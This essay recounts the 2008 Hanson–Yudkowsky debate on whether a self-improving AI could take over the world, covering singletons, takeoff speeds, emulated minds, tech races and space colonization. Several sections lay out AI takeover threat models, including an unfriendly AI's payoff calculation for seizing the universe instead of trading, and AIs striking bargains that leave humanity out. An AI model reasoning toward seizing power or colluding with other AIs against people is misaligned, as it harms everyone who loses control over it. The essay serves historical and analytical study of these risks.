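# A single friendly AI or decentralized competition: forecasts and political temperament in the Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

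## Background: one world authority or many competing powers

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what would happen once machines became as intelligent as people. The argument ran to several dozen posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it could take control of the world, and that someone should therefore build that AI with good goals. Hanson thought such a takeover very unlikely. He expected machine intelligence to spread through an economy of many competitors, roughly as industry had, and he distrusted any plan that ended with one AI in charge.

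The forecasts got most of the attention, but the two men also seemed to want different things. Yudkowsky found a future without any world authority abhorrent, while Hanson had nearly the reverse reaction and disliked the idea of having one. It is hard to tell from the posts whether their forecasts shaped these preferences or the preferences came first. Anyone who expects a takeover has good reason to care who carries it out, whatever their politics, but a prior dislike of central power may also lead someone to find reasons to think a takeover improbable.

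Hanson taught at George Mason University and had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years in computer research. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had helped found, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which MIRI published, consists mostly of their exchange and also includes guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Yudkowsky's employer therefore produced the standard edition, though each chapter links to the original post and its comments. LessWrong, the community site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, recommends the book to readers new to the debate.

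Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that it might come either from programmers or from copying human brains, and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. On 18 November, Hanson judged that their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

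Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The firm keeps its main improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built tools for building better tools in the 1960s. The team was far ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. He thought an AI that redesigns itself was more like the first self-copying molecule or the human brain. In each case, a new way of searching for better designs appeared in one place and outpaced everything else.

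### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, used the term "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" (Bostrom 2005, *What is a Singleton?*, published in a journal in 2006). He borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

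A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, or a human mind that had moved into a computer, enhanced itself and taken over. Bostrom also includes cases with no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count those values and the people who held them as one agency. He would say the same of a moral code whose followers favored one another and could police it well enough that joining became in everybody's interest, provided the code was strict enough to coordinate what the whole world did.

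A singleton also doesn't have to run people's lives. Bostrom compared it to a liberal democratic state, where a great variety of people pursue their own ends. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might only guarantee security and a few other background conditions, and the people living under it might hardly notice it. The definition also allows the other extreme. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry adds that a singleton may obliterate the civilization it takes over.

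The breadth of the term "singleton" matters for the 2008 debate because a person can object to one kind of singleton but not another. Yudkowsky used the word as broadly as Bostrom did. One of his examples was a galactic operating system whose root account, which has power over everything else, is controlled by an 80 percent vote of the population. Hanson mostly objected to an AI that is built by a small project and then takes over. The alternative to all of these is decentralized competition, in which many independent agents hold power and none can overrule the rest.

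Bostrom thought that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but that all of them would be able to solve coordination problems that might defeat a world of many top-level powers. His examples were arms races, which are costly even without a war, and a race to colonize space that would burn up the common resources of space, an outcome he took from a model of Hanson's. He also mentioned the danger that one state or clique would use a decisive technological lead to harm everybody else, and that evolution would move the population toward kinds of life nobody would want.

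Despite these gains, Bostrom saw one large danger, which is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, and good enough surveillance and mind control might make that permanent. When an ordinary state goes bad, other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model. Bostrom added that trying to create a singleton by force could do great harm, and so could trying to prevent one. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

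### Takeoff: how fast, and in how many places

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. It can be fast or slow, and it can stay inside one project or spread across the economy. People who discuss the 2008 debate often use the speed of takeoff as a proxy for how widely it spreads.

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) opens with a short account of the debate that focuses on speed. In his account, Hanson expected the change to take decades of piecemeal invention, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. Alexander argues that in a slow takeoff everyone can see the change coming and nobody except a few very large actors has much say, so the outcome depends on ordinary political and economic competition. In a fast takeoff, he argues, there is little warning, and whoever has the first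 AI controls the process.

Hanson also expected rapid growth. From earlier jumps in the growth rate (animal brains, humans, farming, industry), he projected that the next jump would take a few years at most and would leave the economy doubling every week to every month. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, by Alexander's figure, so even a monthly doubling would be 300 times the present pace. But Hanson denied that the burst would happen inside one machine. In the summary at the end of the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume, Kaj Sotala described him as expecting a more decentralized and less threatening explosion, most likely caused by copied human brains.

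Foom is a fast takeoff confined to one AI, which improves itself until it surpasses the rest of the world. When Yudkowsky was slow to set out the argument for it, Hanson wrote one for him. In his version, a machine can rewrite all of its own code and redesign all of its hardware, which people cannot do with their brains. A machine that works on improving itself gets better at it as it gets smarter, so its growth rate rises. A system that grows faster eventually overtakes a slower one, however far behind it starts, and if its growth advantage is large enough, it could do so in days.

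Yudkowsky preferred to explain this in terms of feedback. Evolution had improved brains, and brains had improved technology, but the results had hardly ever fed back into the brain's design. He thought an AI that applied its ideas to its own design would close that loop. Its progress would stay flat until it passed some threshold, then explode.

Yudkowsky wrote in December that his argument would still hold if foom took two years rather than days. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping something secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. The forecast thus depends on whether the leading project can get out of reach before everybody else notices and copies it or reacts. Hanson had listed factors that affect this. Information leaks, shared standards and trade keep competitors close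 together. Large differences in resources widen the gaps between them, as do designs that depend on a few crucial choices. He thought that innovation had become much leakier over history, which was a large part of why he expected no single winner.

### Hanson before the debate

Hanson had been writing about these matters for fourteen years. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), published in the magazine *Extropy*, started from his impression as an AI researcher that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever faced. Copying one might be easier. If scientists learned how each small unit of a brain, such as a cell or a synapse, responds to its neighbors, they could take a particular brain apart, record every unit and connection, and run the whole thing as a program. Programmers already move software to new machines without understanding it, as long as they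 understand the language it is written in. Hanson called the result an "upload" and later an "em", meaning a working computer emulation of a particular human brain.

He then applied ordinary economics to an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is willing to have copies made, with borrowed money if necessary, whenever a copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Copies need no upbringing or schooling. If even a few uploads reason this way, the wages of contract lawyers fall to nearly the lowest that any of them will accept, and copies of the person who accepts that wage make up a large share of all contract lawyers. The same then happens in other trades.

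Selection would also change what the population cares about. The minds that spread would value life even when it is hard or short, and would give up unprofitable luxuries. Such a mind might see the end of a recently made copy as not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

Hanson described all this without much alarm. He expected total wealth to rise, and people who held shares, land and other capital could stop working and still grow richer. If voters demanded action, he thought politicians would do better to tax uploads and compensate the losers than to forbid copying. A ban would only delay the change unless there were a world government or strong treaties, and even then people might copy in secret. Delay would also make things worse, because hardware would get cheaper in the meantime, which would give the earliest uploads a larger head start over later ones and make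 the transition more abrupt.

Hanson responded to the fear that uploads would rise up and seize everything by asking why short people do not kill all the tall people tonight. He answered that short people have tall friends and know that blond people might be next. He thought the way to keep the peace was to let uploads live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everybody else.

The essay shows that Hanson preferred to let a competitive process run, and to adjust to it, long before he argued with Yudkowsky. This preference was not necessarily a matter of temperament, because he gives a reason for each recommendation, and most of the reasons are forecasts about bans, hardware prices and the causes of revolt. A reader who accepted those reasons could reach the same advice without any prior dislike of central power. Hanson's plan also relies on taxes and on laws that make loans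 enforceable, so he was not against government as such. His guess about the order of inventions has held up less well. Alexander noted in 2022 that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, which made the em scenario look less likely.

### Yudkowsky before the debate

By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years, he came to see that such an AI would not share human values unless someone found a way to make it do so.

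In September 2008, weeks before the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a precaution, taken just to be sure. Friendly AI is his term for a superintelligent AI built so that its goals are reliably good for humanity. In 2001 he did not yet know whether a superintelligence could really devote the whole reachable future to something as worthless as paperclips.

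The plot of an unfinished science-fiction story changed Yudkowsky's mind. It needed a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen with no thinking behind it. He already had two examples of processes that reach very improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection, and this third one made him see that all three squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process. The definition leaves the region open, so a machine could steer the world with great skill toward any end, and greater intelligence would not improve that end. He looked again at the AI design he had drawn up in 1997 and saw that it would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

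In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the shock to late 2002. He had to stop and say publicly that he was not ready to write code. Until then he had believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach superintelligence, the result would be too smart to go wrong. He had also used the familiar argument that a project that slows down for safety will lose to projects that do not. He now saw that being the best available project was no protection. In 2004 he proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a way of choosing a Friendly AI's goals. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

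Yudkowsky wrote these recollections about six years later. He warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years, and a commenter who remembered the period placed the change about a year earlier. The recollections describe a change in his forecast and do not mention world government or rivalry between states. He expected one enormous event both before and after 2002, but he stopped believing that it would turn out well by itself. This fits the view that he wanted a single, carefully built AI because of what he believed about AI. It is also compatible with an older attachment to the idea, since he expected a single event from the start and gives little room in the two posts to a future shaped by many people.

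The two histories also left the men with different attitudes to value drift, the gradual change in what later generations or minds care about. In Hanson's upload world, values drift across a population as selection favors some copies over others, and he forecast this as he might have forecast a fall in wages. Yudkowsky was thinking of drift inside one machine. In the foom he expected by default, an AI built without deep understanding alters itself haphazardly, and its goals shift until it is competent enough to protect whatever goals it has by then, which stay fixed forever. He saw drift as an engineering fault and thought a Friendly AI had to be guaranteed against it.

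### Four questions in one dispute

On 16 November 2008, two days before he set out his and Yudkowsky's points of agreement, Hanson posted "Friendliness Factors", a list of the things that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others. The first version implied that a dominant competitor was unfriendly simply because it dominated. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other could be quite Friendly in his sense if it did not go around killing people or ordering them about. Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. The slip was small, but it confused the forecast that one party will be able to dominate with the judgment that this would be bad.

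Yudkowsky used the phrase "winner-take-all" for a technology that tends to give one party the option of becoming a singleton, and he stressed that this is "not a moral stance". The term implies nothing about whether the party will take the option or what it will do afterward. A person could be sure that AI is such a technology and still dread the outcome.

How good each future would be is a separate question. Yudkowsky called the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". Hanson granted that it was "not obvious that we would not want a singleton", provided we could choose the kind, which was a larger concession than his tone elsewhere suggests.

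His stated worry was the conflict that it might take to create a singleton, and someone can share that worry while thinking a singleton itself would be entirely good. Bostrom had likewise listed the risks of creating a singleton by force separately from the risk of ending up with a bad one.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could have shared every value, agreed about how much harm each outcome would do, and still have given opposite advice because their forecasts differed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project to build a Friendly AI is certain to do one unit of harm by alarming its rivals, and averts fifty units if a hostile AI would otherwise have taken over. If the chance of that takeover is 1 percent, the project averts half a unit on average, which is less than the harm it does. If the chance is 10 percent, it averts five units and is well worth having.

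Political temperament may explain any disagreement that remains after accounting for differences over the forecast, the outcomes and the means. It is a lasting disposition, held before weighing the particular case, to fear errors imposed by a central authority more than losses that nobody coordinated to prevent, or the reverse. It is hard to isolate because it can influence those other judgments. Someone who is more afraid of central errors will tend to find a takeover improbable, undesirable and too damaging to attempt, and will have arguments for each opinion. Yudkowsky suspected a difference of this kind. He wrote that his and Hanson's emotional commitments seemed "something like 180 degrees opposed", but in the same post he said he did not think their real values were so far apart.

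### What would count as evidence of temperament

Both men knew a theorem which implies that two ideally rational people cannot keep disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and each knows what the other thinks. People who do keep disagreeing are therefore tempted to look for a flaw in each other. Yudkowsky distrusted this approach, writing in December that once an argument turns to who is more biased, it "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". Anyone who wants to consider temperament needs evidence of it in what a person argues and recommends.

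One such sign is a preference that stays the same when the forecast changes. A conditional preference is what a person would want if a given forecast were true. To find it, we can ask someone what we should do if a foom is coming, however unlikely they think that is. Yudkowsky asked Hanson almost this question and called the answer a "line of retreat". If Hanson opposed plans for a single AI only because he thought a foom improbable, then supposing a foom to be certain should have changed his position. We can likewise ask Yudkowsky whether he would still want one authority at the top if no AI ever pulled far ahead of the others.

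A fixed preference can come from considered judgment rather than temperament, since a person might have examined several kinds of central power and concluded that each would go wrong for much the same reason. Suspicion is more reasonable when the conclusion stays the same but the reasons change, so that answering one objection brings out another that supports the same conclusion. Temperament may also influence a preference that does change, because it may already have shaped the person's probability estimates.

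Demanding stronger evidence for unwelcome conclusions would be another sign that temperament affects forecasts. Hanson told Yudkowsky that to call AI far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology he would need "a damn good additional argument". He may have been holding an unwelcome conclusion to a higher standard, but he could also have been asking for the extra support that any unprecedented claim needs. To tell which, we should look at how he treated unprecedented claims that he liked. His own forecast of an economy that doubles every month is bold, and he based it on only a few past transitions, though he allowed a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

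Yudkowsky's standards were uneven too. He accepted a loose qualitative argument that minds running a million times faster would speed up progress, and said he would be "downright indignant" if reality turned out otherwise. But before accepting that an AI's goals were safe, he wanted a guarantee that would survive a billion self-modifications. This difference may also have an innocent explanation, since he thought a single misstep with a Friendly AI could be fatal, and it is sensible to ask for more proof where an error would do more harm. Uneven standards are little evidence of temperament when they follow the harm an error would do. They are better evidence when two errors would be about equally harmful and the person still asks for much stronger evidence on the side he dislikes.

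An individualist wants people left free to run their own lives, but may think that freedom safer under one power that guarantees it or under many that check one another. In December 2008 Yudkowsky described himself as "strongly individualistic" and said that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. Hanson's 1994 essay, with its voluntary loans and its preference for taxes over bans, would fit the same label. Yet Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence at the top of the world, and Hanson was wary of the idea. Yudkowsky saw no conflict with his individualism, because the superintelligence he pictured would set up better rules, fade into the background like a law of nature and vanish when nobody needed it any longer. He added that he had no right to program even that picture into the machine. Hanson could look calmly on a competition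 that nobody had imposed and that drove wages down to whatever the most willing worker would accept.

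## November 2008: Hanson's charge of total war and Yudkowsky's case for a singleton

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued most directly about singletons at the end of November 2008. On 29 November Hanson posted *Total Tech Wars*, which quoted Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman and warned against treating a new technology as a fight that one side must win outright. Yudkowsky replied the next day with *Singletons Rule OK*, which explained why he thought a universe with nobody in charge would be mostly wasted. He drew much of his case from Hanson's own work on space colonization.

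### The posts that provoked the charge

The quarrel began over ems. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson described how competing projects might bring them to market. He thought a project would start selling ems once they cost much less than the wages of the people they could replace. The revenue might help that project pull ahead, but regulators and customers would need months or years to accept the product.

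Shulman doubted that events would get that far. Cheap ems would push wages below what a human body needs to live on and upset the military balance, so he expected any American or Chinese president who understood this to nationalize the firm. A government with a lead could pick ems who shared its ideology and would watch one another. It could then disarm the world's dictatorships and solve problems that rival powers cannot, such as how to divide the resources of space. Shulman thought social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might also run such a project if they believed the likely alternative was Hanson's world of bare subsistence.

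Shulman also argued that Hanson's peaceful scenario needed extremely obedient ems. A server farm might run millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, all specialized in a computer language that has just gone out of use. Copies of Bob, trained in the new language, do the same work for less, and the Alices can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. The owners can keep their property only if millions of Alices quietly accept deletion, while most other ems expect the same fate soon. If anyone can secure that much obedience, he argued, a government can use equally obedient ems to create a singleton.

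Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and compared him to Dr. Strangelove. He had understood Shulman to say that a leading power would profit by killing everybody else. Shulman answered that he had made a narrower claim, that self-interest would no longer restrain a power already inclined to abuse outsiders, because people whose labor is worth less than it costs to support them offer little to trade or tax. He thought peace was possible, but that in an arms race over a winner-take-all technology it would require either treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leading developer. He preferred treaties. Hanson's reaction seems stronger than this argument deserved.

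James Miller then predicted that governments would spend trillions on em projects once cheap ems were in sight. He feared that the United States and China would fall into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win and that he would have to write a post about it.

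The last provocation was Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination*, published on 27 November. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive gradually. If one of a hundred groups got self-copying factories a week before the others, he argued, it would still have to design weapons for them to make. Its rivals would have factories that could copy most of their own parts, and some would have nuclear missiles.

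Ems running on computers built by such factories worried him more. If one country had working em researchers a day before anyone else, and they thought ten thousand times as fast as people, they would do about a year's work in an hour. That might be enough to raise their speed to a hundred thousand times human. At that speed, they would do more than ten years' work in the next hour. The country could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that no other country was hiding a trick that made its ems ten times faster still.

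Yudkowsky did not expect this future, because he thought somebody would build a hostile AI first. He wanted to show why small leads become dangerous. Today a laboratory that finds a way to make computers 50 percent faster usually needs a new factory before it can use the discovery. A country with its own atomic factories and em researchers could use it at once, and its researchers, now running faster, would immediately start on the next discovery.

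### Hanson's argument in *Total Tech Wars*

Hanson began by observing that almost any invention helps some people more than others and leaves a few worse off, even when it makes the world richer. Anyone who wants to can therefore describe it as a conflict. Any conflict can also look like a total war to people who believe that the other side wants complete victory and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. They will refuse to cooperate with the enemy and will tolerate little dissent or luxury at home. In a total tech war, people see a technology as this kind of conflict and believe that "our" side must share nothing and get there first.

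Hanson thought that believing in a total war tends to bring one about. He wrote that such a war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Once one powerful group stops trading and starts hoarding, its neighbors may have to do the same, even if they were peaceful before. The war can go on for a long time without shooting, because a patient side may keep growing and turn its wealth into weapons at the end.

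Hanson considered ems the largest of the technological disruptions he thought more likely than not. If scanners and models of brain cells were ready long before computers became cheap, ems would displace workers gradually. But he conceded that if one group made the last modeling breakthrough after computers had become cheap, it could suddenly gain enormous wealth. A group that believed itself to be in a total war might turn that wealth into overwhelming military power. He added that big changes make it harder to predict who will win, which gives hope to whoever is losing and frightens whoever is ahead.

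He denied that any of this made ems special. In his view, most conflicts in modern society happen within a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely hurt others much by spending what they have won. Em firms could seek profits for their shareholders and come to depend on one another, as firms do now, because each expected the others to do the same. Anyone who thought this technology would end in total war had to explain why it differed from other big technologies. Hanson had told Shulman that ems were nothing like nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war, because firms and nations would adopt ems to cut costs.

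History gives this demand some support. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that Benz and Ford got rich from cars, yet Toyota and Tesla matter as much today and every developed country has cars. Computers followed a similar path. But the essay makes an exception for particular military technologies during wars, the kind of use that worried Shulman and Yudkowsky. The general record puts the burden of proof on them, but it doesn't show that they could not meet it.

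Hanson also asked people to discuss total war carefully, because sloppy talk could persuade others that the speaker was preparing for one. He added that governments had wasted a lot of money on races they supposedly had to win, and had overrated both the benefit of being first and the harm of being second.

Hanson's account of self-fulfilling belief depends on what each side wants. If each would rather share as long as the other shares, then whether they fight depends on what they expect of each other, and calmer talk could prevent a war. In Miller's prisoner's dilemma, calmer talk achieves little, because each side does better by racing even if its rival is sure to hold back. Hanson inferred from how rivals usually behave in peacetime that em projects would face the first situation, but he did not show it.

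### Three technology landscapes

Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "total tech war", which he thought might provoke violence. He preferred to ask about the "landscape" of a technology, meaning how much each discovery helps its owner make the next one and how easily others can share in it. He described three possible landscapes.

When the landscape is smooth, nobody can pull far ahead, even if everyone keeps discoveries secret. When it is steep, the result depends on whether people share them. In an invented example, two projects start level, and one improves by 10 percent a month and the other by 8 percent. If they share nothing, the faster project will be about nine times as capable as the slower one after ten years. If they share everything, they can stay level.

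In a landscape with cliffs, by contrast, sharing cannot keep everyone at the same level. After years of open exchange, one participant may make a discovery that would let it take over the world. Or it may stop sharing, keep reading what others publish, and add its own secret research.

A few days earlier Yudkowsky had given a physical example of a cliff, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. While each splitting atom caused on average fewer than one other atom to split, the radiation rose and leveled off each time the team drew the control rod out a little more. The fifty-seventh layer made the reactor behave very differently than it had with 56. The average reached 1.0006, and the radiation began doubling every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, long enough for the radiation to double 14 times,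 an increase of about 16,000 times.

Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology would probably advance steeply and that AI would advance in sudden jumps. He expected single insights to matter more in AI than in nanotechnology. He also thought computers might already be powerful enough to run much better programs than anyone knew how to write, so a software breakthrough could take effect at once. He expected AI projects to have trouble sharing discoveries because their systems would be built so differently. If the projects did keep pace with one another, he feared that their AIs would strike a bargain among themselves and leave humanity out of it.

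The expectation of a single winner can be self-fulfilling only in the steep landscape, where a project that expects its rivals to hoard will hoard too, and the hoarding produces the winner everybody feared. In a smooth landscape, hoarding produces no such winner, and at a cliff, one participant can get the option of taking over even if everyone has been generous. Yudkowsky therefore thought Hanson's warning didn't apply to AI. He said winner-take-all was the natural state of these technologies, and that escaping it would take special effort, if it was possible at all.

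But Hanson was worried about war, and people can fight over a prize that does not exist. Even in a smooth landscape, two countries may each believe that the other is about to become unbeatable, and one of them may attack. The war would kill people without producing a singleton. Hanson's warning is therefore strongest where Yudkowsky's forecast is wrong. It loses much of its force if there is a real cliff, since keeping quiet about the cliff would not remove it.

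Hanson's default was the long record of earlier technologies, and he wanted a reason to depart from it. He accepted that an argument from the landscape might succeed, but he had not yet seen one that did. Yudkowsky started from what he took to be the structure of AI and wanted a reason to think the record applied.

### Trade for 10 or takeover for 1,000

To show what would happen at a cliff, Yudkowsky imagined an unfriendly AI that has nanotechnology when nobody else does. It can share the technology and trade, which gives it 10 units of whatever it wants, or take over the universe, which gives it 1,000. He thought the choice was simple, and asked Hanson whether this was something "true but forbidden to speak".

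With these illustrative numbers, the AI should attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 1 percent, if failing would lose it only the 10 units it would have earned by trading. It would need better odds if failure meant destruction. The comparison also assumes that the AI always has a use for more. This is true of Yudkowsky's standard example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but would be less true of an AI with a small, easily completed goal.

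Hanson answered that if "unfriendly" meant an AI that saw itself as being in a total war, of course it would fight. He wanted a definition that left open whether it would fight. A week earlier he had asked why an unfriendly AI in a society with many other AIs would not use its discoveries to trade. That raises the separate question of whether selfish AIs would obey the law.

The payoff comparison begins after one AI has won a decisive lead, so it does not answer that question. It is an argument against expecting such an AI to trade out of self-interest, but it gives no reason to believe that any AI will get so far ahead. In *Singletons Rule OK* Yudkowsky added another condition, that the AI had not already entered a binding treaty. He allowed that participants might prevent a takeover by making agreements beforehand and enforcing them through constant monitoring or inspection of one another's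 source code.

### What competition would waste

The rest of Yudkowsky's case for a singleton does not depend on a foom. He thought that if many powers spread through space, with none able to overrule the rest and any able to attack any other, they would all spend huge amounts of usable energy on defense and deterrence.

The philosopher Phil Torres later took this worry further in the science magazine Nautilus, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonizing the universe could make human annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejected this Hobbesian picture as largely flawed. Thomas Hobbes thought that people live in a state of war when no common power keeps them in fear.

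Yudkowsky drew on Hanson for his next two objections, citing *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) and *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008). "Hardscrapple" was Hanson's word for a tough life without luxuries. Yudkowsky argued that without a central system of property rights, colonists will race to use up the resources of space. The race will favor those who care only about sending out more colonists, until nearly everyone is like that. A universe that could have been full of happy, safe beings would go mostly to people who seize resources so that their descendants can seize more.

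He mentioned in passing that the universe could be sold to the highest bidder under such a system of property rights. An economist might similarly suggest preventing overfishing by assigning ownership of the fish.

His last objection was about cruelty in private. He imagined a descendant of a serial killer who owns a star-powered computer, runs a septillion (10^24) captive minds on it, and can hold off every rescuer. To prevent this, a civilization would need some way to stop people from doing certain things with their own computers, however far away they live.

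Yudkowsky's conclusion was weaker than the title of his post suggests. He wrote that any satisfactory future needed, "if not a singleton", then "stable global properties" sufficient to save the cosmic commons, prevent life from declining into bare replication and stop hidden torture. A single AI might provide them, but so might a constitution that uploaded people set up among themselves, with the highest powers controlled by majority vote. Treaties might also be enough if they reached everywhere and lasted.

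The arguments therefore support a universal order but don't show that one AI should impose it. They also give Yudkowsky a reason to want such an order even if Hanson was right that no AI would suddenly pull ahead. At this point his preference depended on a forecast of what competition would do to the colonists and the resources they found, rather than on his forecast about takeoff.

### How the cosmic commons burn

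In a 1998 paper, Hanson tried to work out what a wave of interstellar colonists would do, and whether one could already have passed Earth. In his model, a small craft, or "seed", lands at a star or other oasis of resources, grows a colony and sends out more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because Hanson thought any other rule would be hard to enforce against craft moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

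Suppose a colony has built up resources R by the time it launches, each seed costs C, and only one seed in A survives the journey. The colony can then afford R/C seeds, and the number of new colonies it can expect to found is

G = R / (C × A).

If G is greater than 1 at the front of the wave, some colonists there can launch a little sooner or send their seeds farther and still leave enough descendants to carry on. Those descendants will then be ahead of everyone else's. The wave keeps speeding up in this way until G falls to 1, where the front is stable. At that point, a colony that sends out a million seeds will lose 999,999 of them on average, and it will have used for speed all the resources it could have put into a pleasant life.

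Colonists would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey of constant danger, halving the danger at every point means one in a million survives. A million tougher seeds would then produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion plain ones.

This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it, because colonists who prefer comfort fall behind and others reach the best oases first. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. He thought this might explain why Earth seems to be alone among vast unused resources, even if colonists once passed by.

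Thrifty colonists quickly lose ground to wasteful ones who multiply faster. Suppose equal numbers of each set out, and that in each generation the thrifty double while the wasteful triple. The ratio of thrifty to wasteful falls by a third each time, so after 20 generations it is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003. By then there are about a million thrifty colonists for every original one, and about 3.5 billion wasteful colonists for every original one. Once the oases have all been claimed, most will belong to the wasteful.

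The 2008 chapter supports Yudkowsky on timing, though it also creates trouble for him. Hanson wrote that a strong, stable central government could in principle prevent the race by keeping all colonists to nearly the same standard personality for a million years, but it would have to act early. While the region around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, the government can send out richer and better-armed expeditions to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows, colonists who are already moving away fast enough can never be caught. Preventing the race therefore requires global coordination before the first serious colonists leave.

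Hanson no longer thought the race must leave a wasteland behind it. A colony can stay competitive for a long time and still leave a few people at old oases. If even a little of this happens, the regions behind the front become "lively and full" instead of dead and empty, though the best resources are gone. Hanson also assumed that a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, which would reduce the defense burden that Yudkowsky feared. Weapons that destroyed a distant colony without capturing it might still be within an attacker's means. Yudkowsky's picture of almost universal futility fits the front of the wave much better than the space behind it, where most of the colonized universe would be.

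Hanson saw at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants. That was unusually cautious for a scenario that Yudkowsky treated as what happens when nobody is in charge. Hanson wrote that he was neither praising nor criticizing this future, and that whether it repelled him had to depend on what else was realistically possible. Someone with a fixed love of competition would hardly need to add that condition. His detachment is still striking, since Yudkowsky recoiled from the same colonists.

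### Whether there is time for selection

A commenter, Russell, objected that filling space might take too few generations for much evolution. Even 10²² stars would take only about 73 doublings to fill.

This is a good objection to anyone who expects entirely new kinds of colonist to evolve along the way, but it is weaker against selection among kinds that exist at the start. In the example above, the thrifty were heavily outnumbered after 20 generations. The wasteful, who triple each generation, would need only about 46 generations to reach 10²², and by then there would be about eight thrifty colonists for every billion wasteful ones.

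In Hanson's model, the number of generations depends on how far each seed travels before it stops, not on how many times the number of colonies doubles. Each colony at the front leaves only one successor on average, so the number of colonies there need not double with each generation. Hanson assumed that the fastest way to go a very long distance is to stop often. With hops of 100 light-years, a wave would need 1,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide, and with shorter hops it would need more.

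Russell's objection would be stronger if seeds could fly very long distances without stopping. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, contrasts such long-range colonization with Hanson's model, where short distances and many generations give evolutionary pressure time to work. Long-range colonization has few generations, but competition could still change what colonists do, because a plan that saves resources may not be the fastest. Much of the dispute therefore depends on engineering that nobody could judge in 2008.

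The example of doubling and tripling also supposes that thrift slows colonists down in every generation. But thrifty colonists could race as hard as the wasteful ones, then enjoy what was left once the front had moved on. Hanson said his analysis needed "enough" generations, enough variety among colonists and enough stability of character from parent to child. If all the first colonists had the same patient plan and copied it accurately, there would be very little variation for selection to act on. But somebody would have to make sure that nobody else left first, which is the sort of global property Yudkowsky wanted.

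### Whether neighbors could stop atrocities

Russell also thought that stopping a torturer did not require a singleton. A hundred concerned neighbors could point lasers at him, each powered by the whole output of a star, and threaten to fire unless he stopped. Russell was embarrassed that such a simple answer had taken months to find, and this made him doubt how well anybody's intuitions worked in such unfamiliar settings.

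Yudkowsky asked how the neighbors would know, since a computer full of suffering minds looks like any other computer from outside. Russell replied that a healthy society could require everyone to give a verifiable account of roughly what their resources were for. He also thought it unlikely that anyone could build a prison the size of a solar system without using subcontractors or leaving other traces.

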